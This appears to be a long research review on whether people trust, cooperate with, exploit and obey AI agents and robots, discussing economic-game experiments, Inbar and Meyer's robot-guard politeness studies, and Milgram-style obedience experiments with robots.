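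Guilt may be part of the reason players exploit people less than they exploit AI. In another game, players first had to rely on their partner's kindness and could later return it. When the partner had been kind, 43% of players returned the kindness to a human, compared with 22% to an AI. Players who took everything felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI.

### How much difference trust makes

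Trust may still matter to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with an AI, 52 people expected it to cooperate, and 28 of them (54%) cooperated themselves. Subtracting from the published counts shows that 8 of the other 49 (16%) cooperated. That difference is larger than the one between human and AI partners. But this is a correlation, and people often assume that others will act as they would, so some participants may have predicted cooperation because they had already decided to cooperate.

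In Chicken, people's expectations made hardly any difference to whether they cooperated. Against an AI, 57% of the people who expected cooperation cooperated, and so did 53% of those who didn't expect it. Two cooperators get 70 points each, a lone cooperator gets 20, a lone defector gets 100, and two defectors get nothing. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* can expect 20 + 50*p* points from cooperating and 100*p* from defecting. Someone who cares only about points should therefore cooperate when *p* is below 40%.

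Some encounters with robots are more like the game of Chicken than the prisoner's dilemma. A pedestrian may step aside for a heavy patrol robot because she doubts that it will stop. Her distrust then helps the robot complete its task. If she trusted it to brake, she might walk straight across its path. Whether trust increases cooperation with a robot therefore depends partly on what people gain or lose by refusing to give way.

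How often people cooperate with an AI may also depend on where they live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played those games in the earlier study. As second players in the trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants shared with an AI and 66% with a human. The gap was much larger among the Americans, of whom 34% shared with an AI and 75% with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with both.

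Across the two games, 57% of the Japanese participants and 63% of the Americans expected an AI to cooperate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Trust is therefore unlikely to explain why the Americans exploited AIs more. Guilt is a better candidate, since people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. But nobody has shown that guilt causes the cooperation. The study also had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size seen in Japan, so Japanese people may exploit machines too, but less than Americans do.

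Talking to a machine seems to make people more likely to cooperate with it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner. Without any chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When players could chat before every round, their cooperation rate was about eight percentage points higher with the AI than with a human, although the gap had faded by the last games.

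Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no machine penalty (less cooperation with machines than with humans) once people can talk. They had no group of human pairs who played in silence, so their experiment doesn't show whether conversation removed a penalty or the game never had one. Players also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since the AI could punish them in the next round. A visitor who may never see a robot guard again has no such reason, and may not talk with it beyond hearing its request.

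People can trust an artificial partner about as much as a human but help it less. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies comparing how people dealt with humans and with artificial partners that performed equally well. Behavioural trust, such as relying on a partner under uncertainty, was almost the same for both (a difference of −0.02 standard deviations). Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money when nothing requires it, was clearly lower towards artificial partners (−0.65), though only nine studies measured it.

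Choices in economic games did not differ significantly overall (−0.09), which seems to conflict with the machine penalty. But Zhou and colleagues pooled different games, and Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found large differences between roles even within one game. The pooled average could therefore miss a penalty that appears only where people can profit from it.

### Helping, ignoring and obstructing robots

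Most players in these games chose alone at a screen, with no robot present. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the senior author of the 2021 study, applies its result to robots that people meet. She expects people to exploit a robot they realise "will be cooperative no matter what". She adds that if no driver lets driverless cars join the traffic, the cars will cause traffic jams.

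A driver who cuts in front of a driverless car is much like the second player in the trust game. Relying on the car to brake is a kind of trust, but the driver uses it to take the right of way. The visitor at the office door is more like the first player, because she has to hand something over before she learns what the robot will do with it. In the experiments, first players cooperated with machines as much as with people, or only slightly less. People may therefore be less likely to exploit a robot guard than a delivery robot that stops for everyone, at least when the guard asks them to take a risk rather than do it a favour.

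Bu and colleagues filmed people in New York waving rubbish at robot bins, whistling to them and hugging them. Some covered a bin's camera to see what would happen. One man looked at his phone until a bin drove past, quickly tossed his rubbish in and went back to his phone. A woman who had already used a bin acted out the procedure in front of a girl who didn't know what the bins were, asking the robot's permission and thanking it afterwards. This behaviour helped the bins collect rubbish or taught others how to use them, but none of it required much trust, since people lose nothing if a bin mishandles their litter.

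Some people cooperated without taking the robots seriously. A French couple thought the bins were a prank and played along. Passers-by in Tallinn who freed delivery robots from the snow took little risk, and they may have just felt sorry for the machines. People can help a robot out of kindness without trusting it.

The clearest case of obstruction in New York had more to do with the people behind the bins than with the bins themselves. A man followed one bin around, asking passers-by who was responsible for it. When someone said they loved the bins, he pulled it over. Bu and colleagues assumed that he associated the bins with public surveillance, but couldn't ask him. The researchers approached people only after they had interacted with a bin, and fourteen of those interviewed also raised concerns about the cameras. Some people may therefore interact with a robot while distrusting whoever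 receives its pictures.

Bu and colleagues didn't measure trust, and their interviews probably make the public look friendlier than it was. People who disliked the bins tended to leave or refuse an interview. A study that asked only willing interviewees about trust would miss many of the people it needs for comparison, those who ignored or obstructed the robot.

### Measuring trust and cooperation separately

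To link trust to cooperation, researchers need to compare how often people comply when they trust a robot and when they don't. Suppose 100 visitors meet the guard at the office door. Eighty trust it, and 72 of those open their bags. Of the 20 who don't trust it, 17 open their bags. Compliance is therefore 90% among those who trust the robot and 85% among those who don't. But 72 of the 89 people who comply trust it, so a researcher who questioned only those 89 would get the impression that trust mattered a great deal.

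Asking about trust can change the result. Weerawardhana and colleagues warn that asking people whether they complied because they trusted the robot may prompt them to say yes. Asking before the robot makes its request might make visitors warier. A researcher could ask half of the visitors before the request and half after, and check whether the two groups' answers or compliance differ. The researcher should ask separately about the robot and its guarantor.

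Researchers should also ask people what they thought could go wrong and whether they felt free to refuse. They could make refusal easier by adding a second entrance with a human guard, and vary the risk by having the robot ask some visitors to show a leaflet and others to hand over an identity card. If trust makes people comply, it should make more difference for the card than for the leaflet. The economic games suggest also asking how bad people would feel if they let the robot down, because people who trust a machine equally may feel very different obligations towards it.

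Even with all these measurements, a correlation wouldn't show that trust came first. To test that, the researcher has to change people's trust and nothing else, for example by telling a random half of the visitors that the robot deletes its pictures immediately and telling the other half nothing. A friendlier greeting would be less useful because it might make visitors trust the robot more but would also make refusing feel ruder, and either effect could lead more of them to open their bags.

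## Politeness and the robot guard

People who see pictures of a robot guard judge it fairer, friendlier and less intimidating when its words are polite. This is the main result of Inbar and Meyer's *Politeness Counts* (2019), which reports four experiments about a guard inspecting bags at the entrance to an office building. The paper's first sentence is their claim about intuitive trust, which they base on these experiments, but they measured neither trust nor cooperation in any of them.

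### Why a request for a bag needs softening

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson base their theory of politeness on "face", the public image that people try to protect. Part of face is the wish to act without interference. A guard that tells a visitor to open her bag threatens this part of her face, but wording can soften the threat. A guard that asks "Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" treats her as someone who could say no, even if she can't get in without agreeing.

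Brown and Levinson proposed that the weight of such a threat, *W*, is a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how large an imposition the request is in their culture. The greater the weight, the more the speaker needs to soften the request. A robot guard is a stranger asking for something fairly large, so *D* and *R* are both high. *P* depends on how the visitor sees robots. If she thinks of the robot as a machine that ought to serve her, a bare command from it should offend her more than the same command from a human officer.

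Shoshana Blum-Kulka, who studied requests, described politeness as a balance between being clear and not being coercive. She used a scale of nine types of request that runs from the most direct, a plain order ("Move your car"), to the least direct, a mild hint ("We don't want any crowding"). Inbar and Meyer present the scale as running from least to most polite, but Blum-Kulka found that people judged conventional questions, such as "Could you move your car?", more polite than hints. This doesn't affect Inbar and Meyer's results, because their guard never hints.

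### The experiments

Inbar and Meyer began with a pilot in an Israeli classroom, where 30 people looked at printed scenes of a humanoid robot checking people at a building's entrance. According to *Mind your manners, robot* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, people's attitude to the robot depended largely on whether they found it polite or threatening.

In the first of the four later studies, 99 Americans did a similar task online. Each saw eight pictures, in random order, of a muscular metal robot facing someone at the door. That person was young or old and male or female, and the robot's speech bubble was polite or impolite. After each picture, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5. The polite robot scored higher than the impolite one for fairness (3.20 versus 2.41) and friendliness (3.52 versus 1.66), and lower for intimidation (3.31 versus 4.27).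 Even the polite robot scored above the midpoint for intimidation, perhaps because of its build, which Inbar and Meyer considered vaguely intimidating.

They reported the size of these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that politeness accounts for after setting aside variation from other factors in the analysis. It was 0.45 for fairness, 0.50 for intimidation and 0.77 for friendliness, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.14 large. But everyone in this study rated both the polite and the impolite robot, so the calculation also sets aside stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high scores. The figures would probably have been much smaller if each person had seen only one version.

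In the second study, Inbar and Meyer asked 118 people to rate the politeness of six requests, with no guard involved. The requests combined two opening words with three ways of asking for a bag. In the third study, 101 people saw pictures of either a robot or a human guard making four of these requests. The table shows the average ratings from both studies on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Request | Polite (study 2) | Intimidating (study 3) | Fair (study 3) | Friendly (study 3) |
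|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag? | 4.62 | 2.49 | 3.80 | 4.03 |
| Hello. Could I inspect your bag? | 3.86 | not used | not used | not used |
| Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag? | 2.52 | 3.44 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| Stop. Could I inspect your bag? | 2.23 | not used | not used | not used |
| Hello. Give me your bag for inspection. | 2.16 | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.81 |
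| Stop. Give me your bag for inspection. | 1.17 | 4.25 | 2.07 | 1.48 |

Of the two middle requests in the third study, "Hello. Give me your bag" is less polite than "Stop. Would you mind", but people judged the guard who used it fairer (3.05 compared with 2.74) and slightly friendlier. Inbar and Meyer didn't report a test of either difference, so both could be due to chance.

Still, the opening word seems to account for much of the effect. The third study combined each of two openings with each of two ways of asking. On average, changing "Stop" to "Hello" raised fairness by 1.02 points, while changing the order to a question raised it by 0.71. Friendliness rose by 1.36 and 1.19 points, respectively. The way of asking mattered slightly more only for intimidation, which fell by 0.91 points with the question and 0.85 with "Hello".

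People may have judged the guard unfair because it seemed to suspect the visitor, and not only because it was impolite. A guard shouts "Stop" at someone who seems to have done something wrong, whereas "Hello" suggests a routine check. Following "Stop" with a courteous question doesn't remove the suspicion. A researcher could separate the effects of politeness and suspicion by comparing "Stop. I check everyone's bag" with "Hello. I'd like to check your bag because you look nervous".

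In the fourth study, 213 people watched 12-second animations in which someone crosses a street, climbs a few steps and meets a robot or human guard. The guard's request, either the most or the least polite of the six, appeared as a subtitle. Polite guards scored higher than impolite ones for fairness (4.17 against 2.31) and friendliness (4.27 against 1.57), and lower for intimidation (2.20 against 4.14). These gaps were slightly wider than with still pictures. Inbar and Meyer also asked this time whether the guard's behaviour was appropriate, and polite guards again scored higher (4.25 against 2.11). Partial eta squared ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

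### Who is asked, and who is asking

Inbar and Meyer expected people to be harder on a robot that was rude to an old woman than on one that was rude to a young man. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts the same wherever age brings status, because age then raises *P*. But the age and sex of the person at the door made no significant difference in the pilot or in any later study.

Meyer suggested after the pilot that the robot had been so rude that nothing else mattered to participants. The third study counts against this, since it included milder requests and the result was the same. The questions may partly explain the result. Participants rated how fair the guard was, and someone can think a guard equally unfair in two pictures while feeling sorrier for the old woman. Asking how badly the guard had treated the particular person in each picture might have shown a difference.

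The third and fourth studies also found no significant difference between robot and human guards. Inbar and Meyer speculate, cautiously, that people may expect much the same behaviour from both. But these results don't rule out a difference. Each participant saw only one kind of guard. If the two groups were equal in size, the fourth study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the third had the same chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.6. Either could easily have missed a smaller difference.

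To show that people judge the two guards alike, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.3 points, and then show that every plausible value of the difference is smaller than that. Readers can't check this, because Inbar and Meyer didn't publish separate averages for robots and humans. People may also use the scale differently for each guard, so a 4 for friendliness could mean "friendly for a robot" in one group and "friendly for a security guard" in the other.

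In *Good Robot, Bad Robot*, a paper on service staff, customers marked down human employees more than robots for breaking social norms, and gave humans more credit for following them. If the same were true of guards, courtesy would affect a robot's ratings less than a human's.

People also seem readier to give way to a human than to a robot. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, asked 335 people whether they would let a delivery robot take a lift before them, and then whether they would let a human courier who behaved the same way go first. In three of the six groups, significantly more people would yield to the human; in one of these, 72% would yield to the human and 50% to the robot. The comparison is uneven, since participants had watched a video of the robot but had to imagine the courier.

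Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher at Surrey Business School, also found lower compliance with robots. In one of her experiments, people followed a robot's instructions even less than a sign's. In an interview (SKEMA, *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, 2025), she attributes this to people feeling that a robot doesn't treat them with respect. Making the robot more human-like didn't help. She says the effect may be weaker in law enforcement, where people obey to avoid a fine or jail.

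By contrast, a qualitative study by Zhang, Bove and Scaraboto (2024), *Transforming Captive Service Experiences and Compliance Dynamics Through Robots*, found that replacing human officers with robots eased people's anxiety and made their treatment seem fairer. Whether a robot starts at a disadvantage may therefore depend on what people thought of the humans it replaced.

### From impressions to cooperation

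Inbar and Meyer's participants watched a guard speak to somebody else and had no bag to hand over themselves. Fairness and friendliness resemble integrity and benevolence, two of the three judgements on which Mayer and colleagues base trust. Inbar and Meyer didn't ask about the third, ability. They write that there was no indication that a less polite robot might seem more capable, but none of their questions could have revealed this.

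Some of the results are also nearly true by definition. A guard that says "Hello. Would you mind" is acting in a friendly way, so we would expect people to rate it as friendlier. The fairness result is more informative. Inbar and Meyer point out that people didn't take fairness to mean treating everyone equally, and studies of police have likewise linked fairness to respectful treatment. But participants saw a picture of the guard with only one visitor, so they couldn't tell how it treated anyone else and had little except its manners to judge by.

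Repetition may also have exaggerated the effect. In the third study, each person rated 16 scenes with the same guard at the same door, and the most obvious difference between scenes was the wording. A real visitor hears one request and has nothing to compare it with. The order of the scenes was random, so Inbar and Meyer could test this with their existing data by comparing only the first scene each person rated.

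The ratings don't show whether politeness would make people cooperate more or less. The impolite guards were more intimidating, and people may open their bags for a guard because it intimidates them. Inbar and Meyer accept that seeming less intimidating could be a drawback, depending on the image a guard is meant to have. Other researchers have tested in the field whether a robot guard's aggressive gestures make people obey.

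Babel and colleagues come closer to providing the missing evidence, because they measured both trust and the intention to comply. Their participants watched a first-person video in which a humanoid robot carrying food arrives at a lift too small for both it and the participant. The robot says either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explains that the food is getting cold. Participants who let it go first had to wait in front of the screen for 30 seconds.

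People trusted the robot more when it asked politely, but the effect was small. The published statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.02, far smaller than any in Inbar and Meyer's studies. Babel and colleagues asked about trust rather than friendliness, and each participant heard only one wording, as a real bystander would.

Politeness probably made people more willing to give way to the robot, although Babel and colleagues conclude that the polite request was no more effective than the command. They compared the two in three pairs of groups, which differed in what people had been told to expect and in what the robot did. More people gave way to the polite request in every pair: 83% compared with 65%, 68% compared with 50%, and 62% compared with 56%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each pair contained only about 110 people. Averaged over all three pairs,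 the figures are 71% and 57%, and with 335 participants a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

That still doesn't show that trust was the reason, since politeness also makes refusing feel ruder, and Babel and colleagues didn't test what caused the difference. The command also produced more reactance, the mix of anger and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom. Brown and Levinson would predict something close to this, and reactance could reduce compliance without any change in trust.

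Expectations mattered too. Babel and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it was programmed to be dominant and wouldn't always give way. Among people who expected the robot to wait, and whose robot did wait, even the polite request produced more reactance than no request, but among those who expected a dominant robot, it produced less. The 83% who gave way had expected a dominant robot and then heard it ask politely. A visitor who already knows that a building's robots search bags may therefore take a polite request better than someone who thought the robot was there to give directions.

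### Live encounters

Inbar and Meyer expected politeness to have a stronger effect in real life, where people might have to confront the robot themselves. Brown and Levinson's theory partly supports this, because an onlooker's own freedom isn't under threat. But a real visitor has much more to attend to than the robot's words, since she may be late and is facing a machine as tall as she is.

A live experiment with a robotic arm suggests that such distractions matter. In *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2021) had the arm lay a table for 30 engineering students and 20 older adults. The polite version followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly. It introduced itself on a screen, asked when to start and which utensils to bring, and thanked the user at the end. The plain version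 only displayed "setting the table" and "finish".

The students' trust rose from 3.58 out of 5 with the plain version to 4.33 with the polite one. Among the older adults it rose from 3.80 to 4.05. That increase was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people a real effect could easily go undetected. Half of the older adults noticed no difference between the versions, compared with one of the 30 students. Kumar and colleagues think the older adults may have been concentrating on the arm and its movements. Someone meeting a robot guard for the first time could be just as preoccupied.

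Manners alone may not explain the students' result. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the polite version also involved more interaction and gave people more control over what the arm did. A guard can't give people as much control, because it has to insist on seeing the bag.

The group later extended the work to eight experiments with 203 people, using the arm and a small wheeled robot, both on video and in person. Politeness again increased trust. However, people did not trust a robot that followed all three rules detectably more than one that followed only "don't impose", the rule that a guard is bound to break. People also trusted the robots more in person, but this doesn't show that politeness had a larger effect there, so the experiments don't settle whether Inbar and Meyer's expectation is right.

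A robot that chats freely can be courteous or rude in many more ways. In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to give a humanoid robot either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality. In their laboratory, 63 people each played a game with one of these robots, which tried to guess what they were drawing within 30 seconds. The disagreeable robot put its hand to its face when it guessed wrong. People liked the agreeable robot more, and there were signs that they did better at the game with it, but they were no more motivated. A separate program recognised the drawings for both robots, so any improvement probably came from how people drew. Becker and colleagues didn't measure trust, and people join a drawing game willingly.

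Politeness may help more in some settings than in others. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a systematic review by Ribino, which found that people trusted and accepted polite AI systems more, particularly in health care and education. In the studies summarised in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), a playful tone was no more persuasive than a factual one, but people complied more when a robot's tone suited the seriousness of the task. A robot guard could apply both findings by being polite but serious.

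Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that, after a mistake, people lose trust in a friendly robot faster than in a less friendly one. If so, a polite guard could lose its advantage after an error such as mistaking a phone charger for a knife.

Designers who let a language model choose a guard's words also depend on the model's norms of politeness. Inbar and Meyer saw similar patterns in Israel and the United States, but they wrote the requests themselves and tested only 30 people in Israel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test of *taarof*, the Persian system of courtesy in which people may, for example, refuse an offer several times before accepting it. Where *taarof* was expected, leading models scored more than 40% below native speakers and tended towards Western directness. A guard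 using such a model might make a request that is polite by American standards but seems curt to a Persian-speaking visitor.

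## Appearance, authority and obedience

People may obey a tall, humanoid robot in a doorway for three reasons. The robot may look capable of doing its job. It may look human enough that people apply ordinary social rules to it. Or people may believe that the robot, or whoever sent it, has the right to give the order, a belief researchers call perceived legitimacy.

On Mayer and colleagues' account, judging a robot capable is part of trusting it, but accepting its right to give orders is not. A driver who thinks a parking warden careless and unkind may still pay the fine because they accept that the council is entitled to the money. If people obey robots mainly because they accept the robots' right to give orders, intuitive trust explains less of this cooperation than Inbar and Meyer suppose.

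### Height

Tall people tend to seem more competent and authoritative than short people, and others comply with them more. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for a robot that looks nothing like a person. They built the robot, a service table on wheels, from stackable modules so they could make it 95 or 132 centimetres tall without changing anything else.

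Each of 44 students met one version. After the student had spent ten minutes on a laptop task, a researcher said that the experiment was over and left to fetch the course credit. A hidden researcher then steered the table into the room and stopped it in front of the student's armchair. A tablet on top invited the student to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions.

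The robot's height hardly affected whether students picked up the tablet (17 of 22 did so with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one). But they agreed to answer an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and only 80.6 for the tall one. The evidence for this difference is borderline (*p* = 0.05). If height made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twenty.

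Students rated the two versions almost equally competent (5.37 out of 9 for the short one and 5.55 for the tall one), so perceived competence doesn't explain the gap. They felt more discomfort with the tall robot (2.74 compared with 1.87). In interviews, they attributed their decision to helpfulness, curiosity or lack of time, and not to anything about the robot. Such answers would be expected if the reaction was intuitive, but Faber and colleagues didn't measure trust, and discomfort is not quite the same as distrust.

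The armchair may have mattered too. A robot 132 centimetres tall probably stood above a seated student's eye level, and in a 2016 study by Hiroi and Ito, people preferred to talk with a robot that stayed below theirs. Most adults standing at an office door would look down at both versions of the table.

A 2013 study by Rae and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. Its participants talked with a person shown on a mobile robot's screen, and that person had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. The results possibly differ because Rae's participants were responding to a human who spoke through a robot, while Faber's were deciding whether to do a favour for a robotic table. People do favours out of goodwill, and a robot that seems cute may attract more of it. A robot guard gives orders, so being short might not help it in the same way.

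A robot's manner may do more than its height to make it seem capable. Gonzalez-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, found that high-school students were most convinced by a robot that seemed certain. A visitor who has just met a robot guard can't tell whether its certainty is justified.

### Human-likeness and physical presence

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested how long people would continue a difficult task because a coach told them to. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and after each image a coach called Alex told them how many they had found. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, at first politely and finally by calling it "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended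 the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured persistence as the time between the first request and the fifth.

After every 25 images, the screen showed participants an invented score slightly above the pass mark, which gave them some reason to think the coach was wrong. They could also overrule the coach by repeating their request, and two people did this so quickly that their compliance time was zero.

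In the first study, 60 civilians each had one of three coaches: a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner in a 3D-printed shell. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, the Nao scores about 46 and the Roomba in its shell less than 1. People practised for another 21.5 minutes on average with the woman, 9.6 with the Nao and 9.8 with the Roomba.

Looking human gave the Nao no detectable advantage over a robot vacuum cleaner. But only 20 people had each robot as a coach, and the published figures are compatible with a true difference of more than four minutes in either direction. The two robots had the same synthetic voice and said the same things, so the study tested only how they looked. Haring and colleagues suggest that human-like behaviour may matter more than human-like looks.

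The half of the participants who had the coach in the room continued for 15.6 minutes on average, and the half who saw it on live video continued for 11.7. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), and just reached it when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before asking to stop (*p* = 0.047). This result is consistent with an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, in which more people complied with an unusual request when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. Studies that use videos of robot guards may therefore underestimate how many people would obey one in person.

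The second study added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, in case the first two robots had been too small and cute to be obeyed. The participants were 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy. They continued for 27.6 minutes with a human coach, 11.4 with the Roomba, 8.8 with the Nao and 7.8 with Baxter. The differences between the robots were not significant, and the study found no evidence that people obey bigger robots more. Military training didn't seem to make people more obedient to robots either, since the civilians had continued for about as long.

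Rank may have widened the gap between the human and the robots in the second study. The woman who coached the cadets was in her fourth year at the academy, and most participants were in their first. They may have obeyed her because she was senior to them as well as because she was human. The ten minutes or so that people gave the robots are also hard to interpret, because no group practised without a coach, and some participants might have carried on for a few minutes without one.

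### Obedience in the laboratory

Haring and colleagues adapted the coach's four prompts from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. When they hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on, and many continued to the end. Most researchers who study obedience to robots use boring tasks instead, which also make people want to stop but are less likely to distress them.

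In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000. The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or a Nao robot controlled by a hidden operator. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, participants were told twice that they could quit at any time. The researchers counted people as obedient if they worked for the full 80 minutes instead of objecting five times. By this measure, 86% obeyed the man and 46% obeyed the robot.

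Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended the experiment to robots with other bodies. With a disc-shaped robot, 38% of people continued to the end, and with a computer server that had lights and sounds, 50% did. They found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was acting by itself. They suggest that obedience may be more strongly related to how much authority people think a robot has. This is plausible, because half the people continued to the end with the server, which had no face or humanlike body to make it seem like a person in charge.

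Two Polish studies found smaller differences in how much people obeyed humans and robots. In one, by Konrad Maj and colleagues, people changed computer file extensions while supervised by a human or by Pepper, a humanoid robot. Their university describes this research in *When robot becomes boss*. In the other, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor or a robot told people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

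| Task | Measure | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Canada | Worked for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Changing file extensions, Poland | Obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Giving electric shocks, Poland | Continued to the end | About 90% | About 90% |
| Finding vehicles, American civilians | Extra practice | 21.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Finding vehicles, American cadets | Extra practice | 27.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

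The result for electric shocks conflicts with the others less than it seems. Grzyb and colleagues tested only 20 people with each authority figure. If 18 of 20 obeyed in both groups, the true rates could still differ by almost 19 percentage points. Researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap like the one in the other Polish study. Also, when nearly everyone obeys the robot, obedience to a human can't be much higher.

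The tasks may also explain part of the conflict. Someone who spends 80 minutes renaming files has time to question why she is following a small robot's instructions. In Milgram's procedure, each shock is only slightly stronger than the last, so there is no obvious point at which to refuse.

People can obey a robot but put less effort into the work. In Maj's study, participants working under the robot changed an average of 224 files and took 82 seconds per file, compared with 355 files and 23 seconds under the human. The robot group's averages can't describe a typical participant, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few very slow people probably raised the average time. Haring and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who kept practising for a robot were as accurate as those who did so for a human.

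The people who obeyed may not have trusted the robot. In the Canadian file-renaming experiment, participants argued with the Nao and tried to avoid the task, and some thought it was malfunctioning, but many kept going. Someone who obeys a robot she thinks is broken isn't relying on its ability, though she may be relying on the researchers who put it there.

### Borrowed authority

In each of these experiments, a researcher introduced the robot to participants and gave it the role of experimenter or coach. Chang, Rea and colleagues argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025) that the robot's authority therefore came from a human. Someone who renames files for the robot Jim has agreed to take part in a university study and may be obeying the university. Cormier and colleagues themselves wrote that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person.

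A robot can gain authority from the person it resembles. An android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor, persuaded people to do questionable things, such as shredding documents or taking a USB key from a hidden box. The effect depended on participants knowing about his achievements.

The objection weakens the conclusion that robots have authority of their own. It matters less for predicting what people will do at an office door, because a robot guard's authority also comes from someone else, either the building's owner or a security company. The objection also means that perceived legitimacy, rather than intuitive trust, could explain why people cooperate. If the visitor opens her bag because she accepts the owner's right to have bags searched, the robot's build and voice may not matter much.

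Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone. In Taiwan, they showed 942 people videos of the robot, Pepper, guiding a visitor round a history museum. In one version, it gave short answers, moved steadily and looked at the visitor before commenting on what she did. In the other, it chatted freely, varied its speed and the timing of its replies, and commented on her actions with its back turned. The researchers expected the second version to suggest unusual abilities or a hidden human operator, and so to seem more authoritative.

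Viewers then imagined Pepper asking them for four things, such as a donation or help getting to its charger. They agreed to slightly more requests from the chatty robot (3.53 on average, compared with 3.42) but sensed less authority in the room with it (3.87 out of 7, compared with 4.09). Across the experiment, people who sensed more authority agreed to more requests, so the chatty robot must have gained compliance in some other way, perhaps by being more pleasant to deal with.

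The viewers' comments show that people can accept a robot's authority without feeling bound by it. Some said the robot had authority because it represented the museum. Many said they had a right to decide for themselves, whether or not it had authority. The requests were easy to agree to, since nobody gave money or walked anywhere. Most people in both groups accepted nearly all of them.

### Robots in charge and robots that help

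Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, compared a robot in charge with one that was only helping. They randomly assigned 32 people to two versions of an experiment. In one, the robot, Pepper, was the experimenter. It called people into the room, told them to sit down and gave them memory and attention tasks, with no human present. In the other, Saunderson ran the experiment and said Pepper was there to help. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and could then change their answer.

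The helper robot was more persuasive than the robot in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men. Each version had only 16 participants, so the separate figures for men and women come from very few people. Pepper also controlled small sums of money, and it was more persuasive when it offered rewards for correct answers than when it threatened penalties for wrong ones.

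People in Saunderson and Nejat's experiment were less willing to believe Pepper when it was in charge, which seems to conflict with the idea that people obey robots they see as authorities. This may be because changing an answer is different from obeying an order. Someone who changes her answer to a puzzle must think the robot could be right, whereas someone who renames files need only accept that the robot has the right to tell her to. The participants who took their instructions from Pepper still obeyed it, and everyone in the experiment finished the session.

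Another possible reason is that a human researcher recommended the "peer" robot, which may have given it more authority than the robot in charge. People who met the robot in charge found no human in the room, and Saunderson, watching by camera, saw most of them look uncomfortable for up to two minutes. A further version of the experiment, in which a researcher introduced Pepper as being in charge and then left, would separate the effect of the robot's role from that of the human's recommendation.

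Saunderson attributes the result to Pepper's lack of legitimacy. He says people accept an authority when they feel they have something in common with it and trust it to achieve a shared goal. The participants had no history with Pepper and little in common with what he calls "a bag of wires and bolts". On this view, trust is part of what makes an authority legitimate. For example, a visitor may accept a search more readily if she trusts the guard to look only for weapons.

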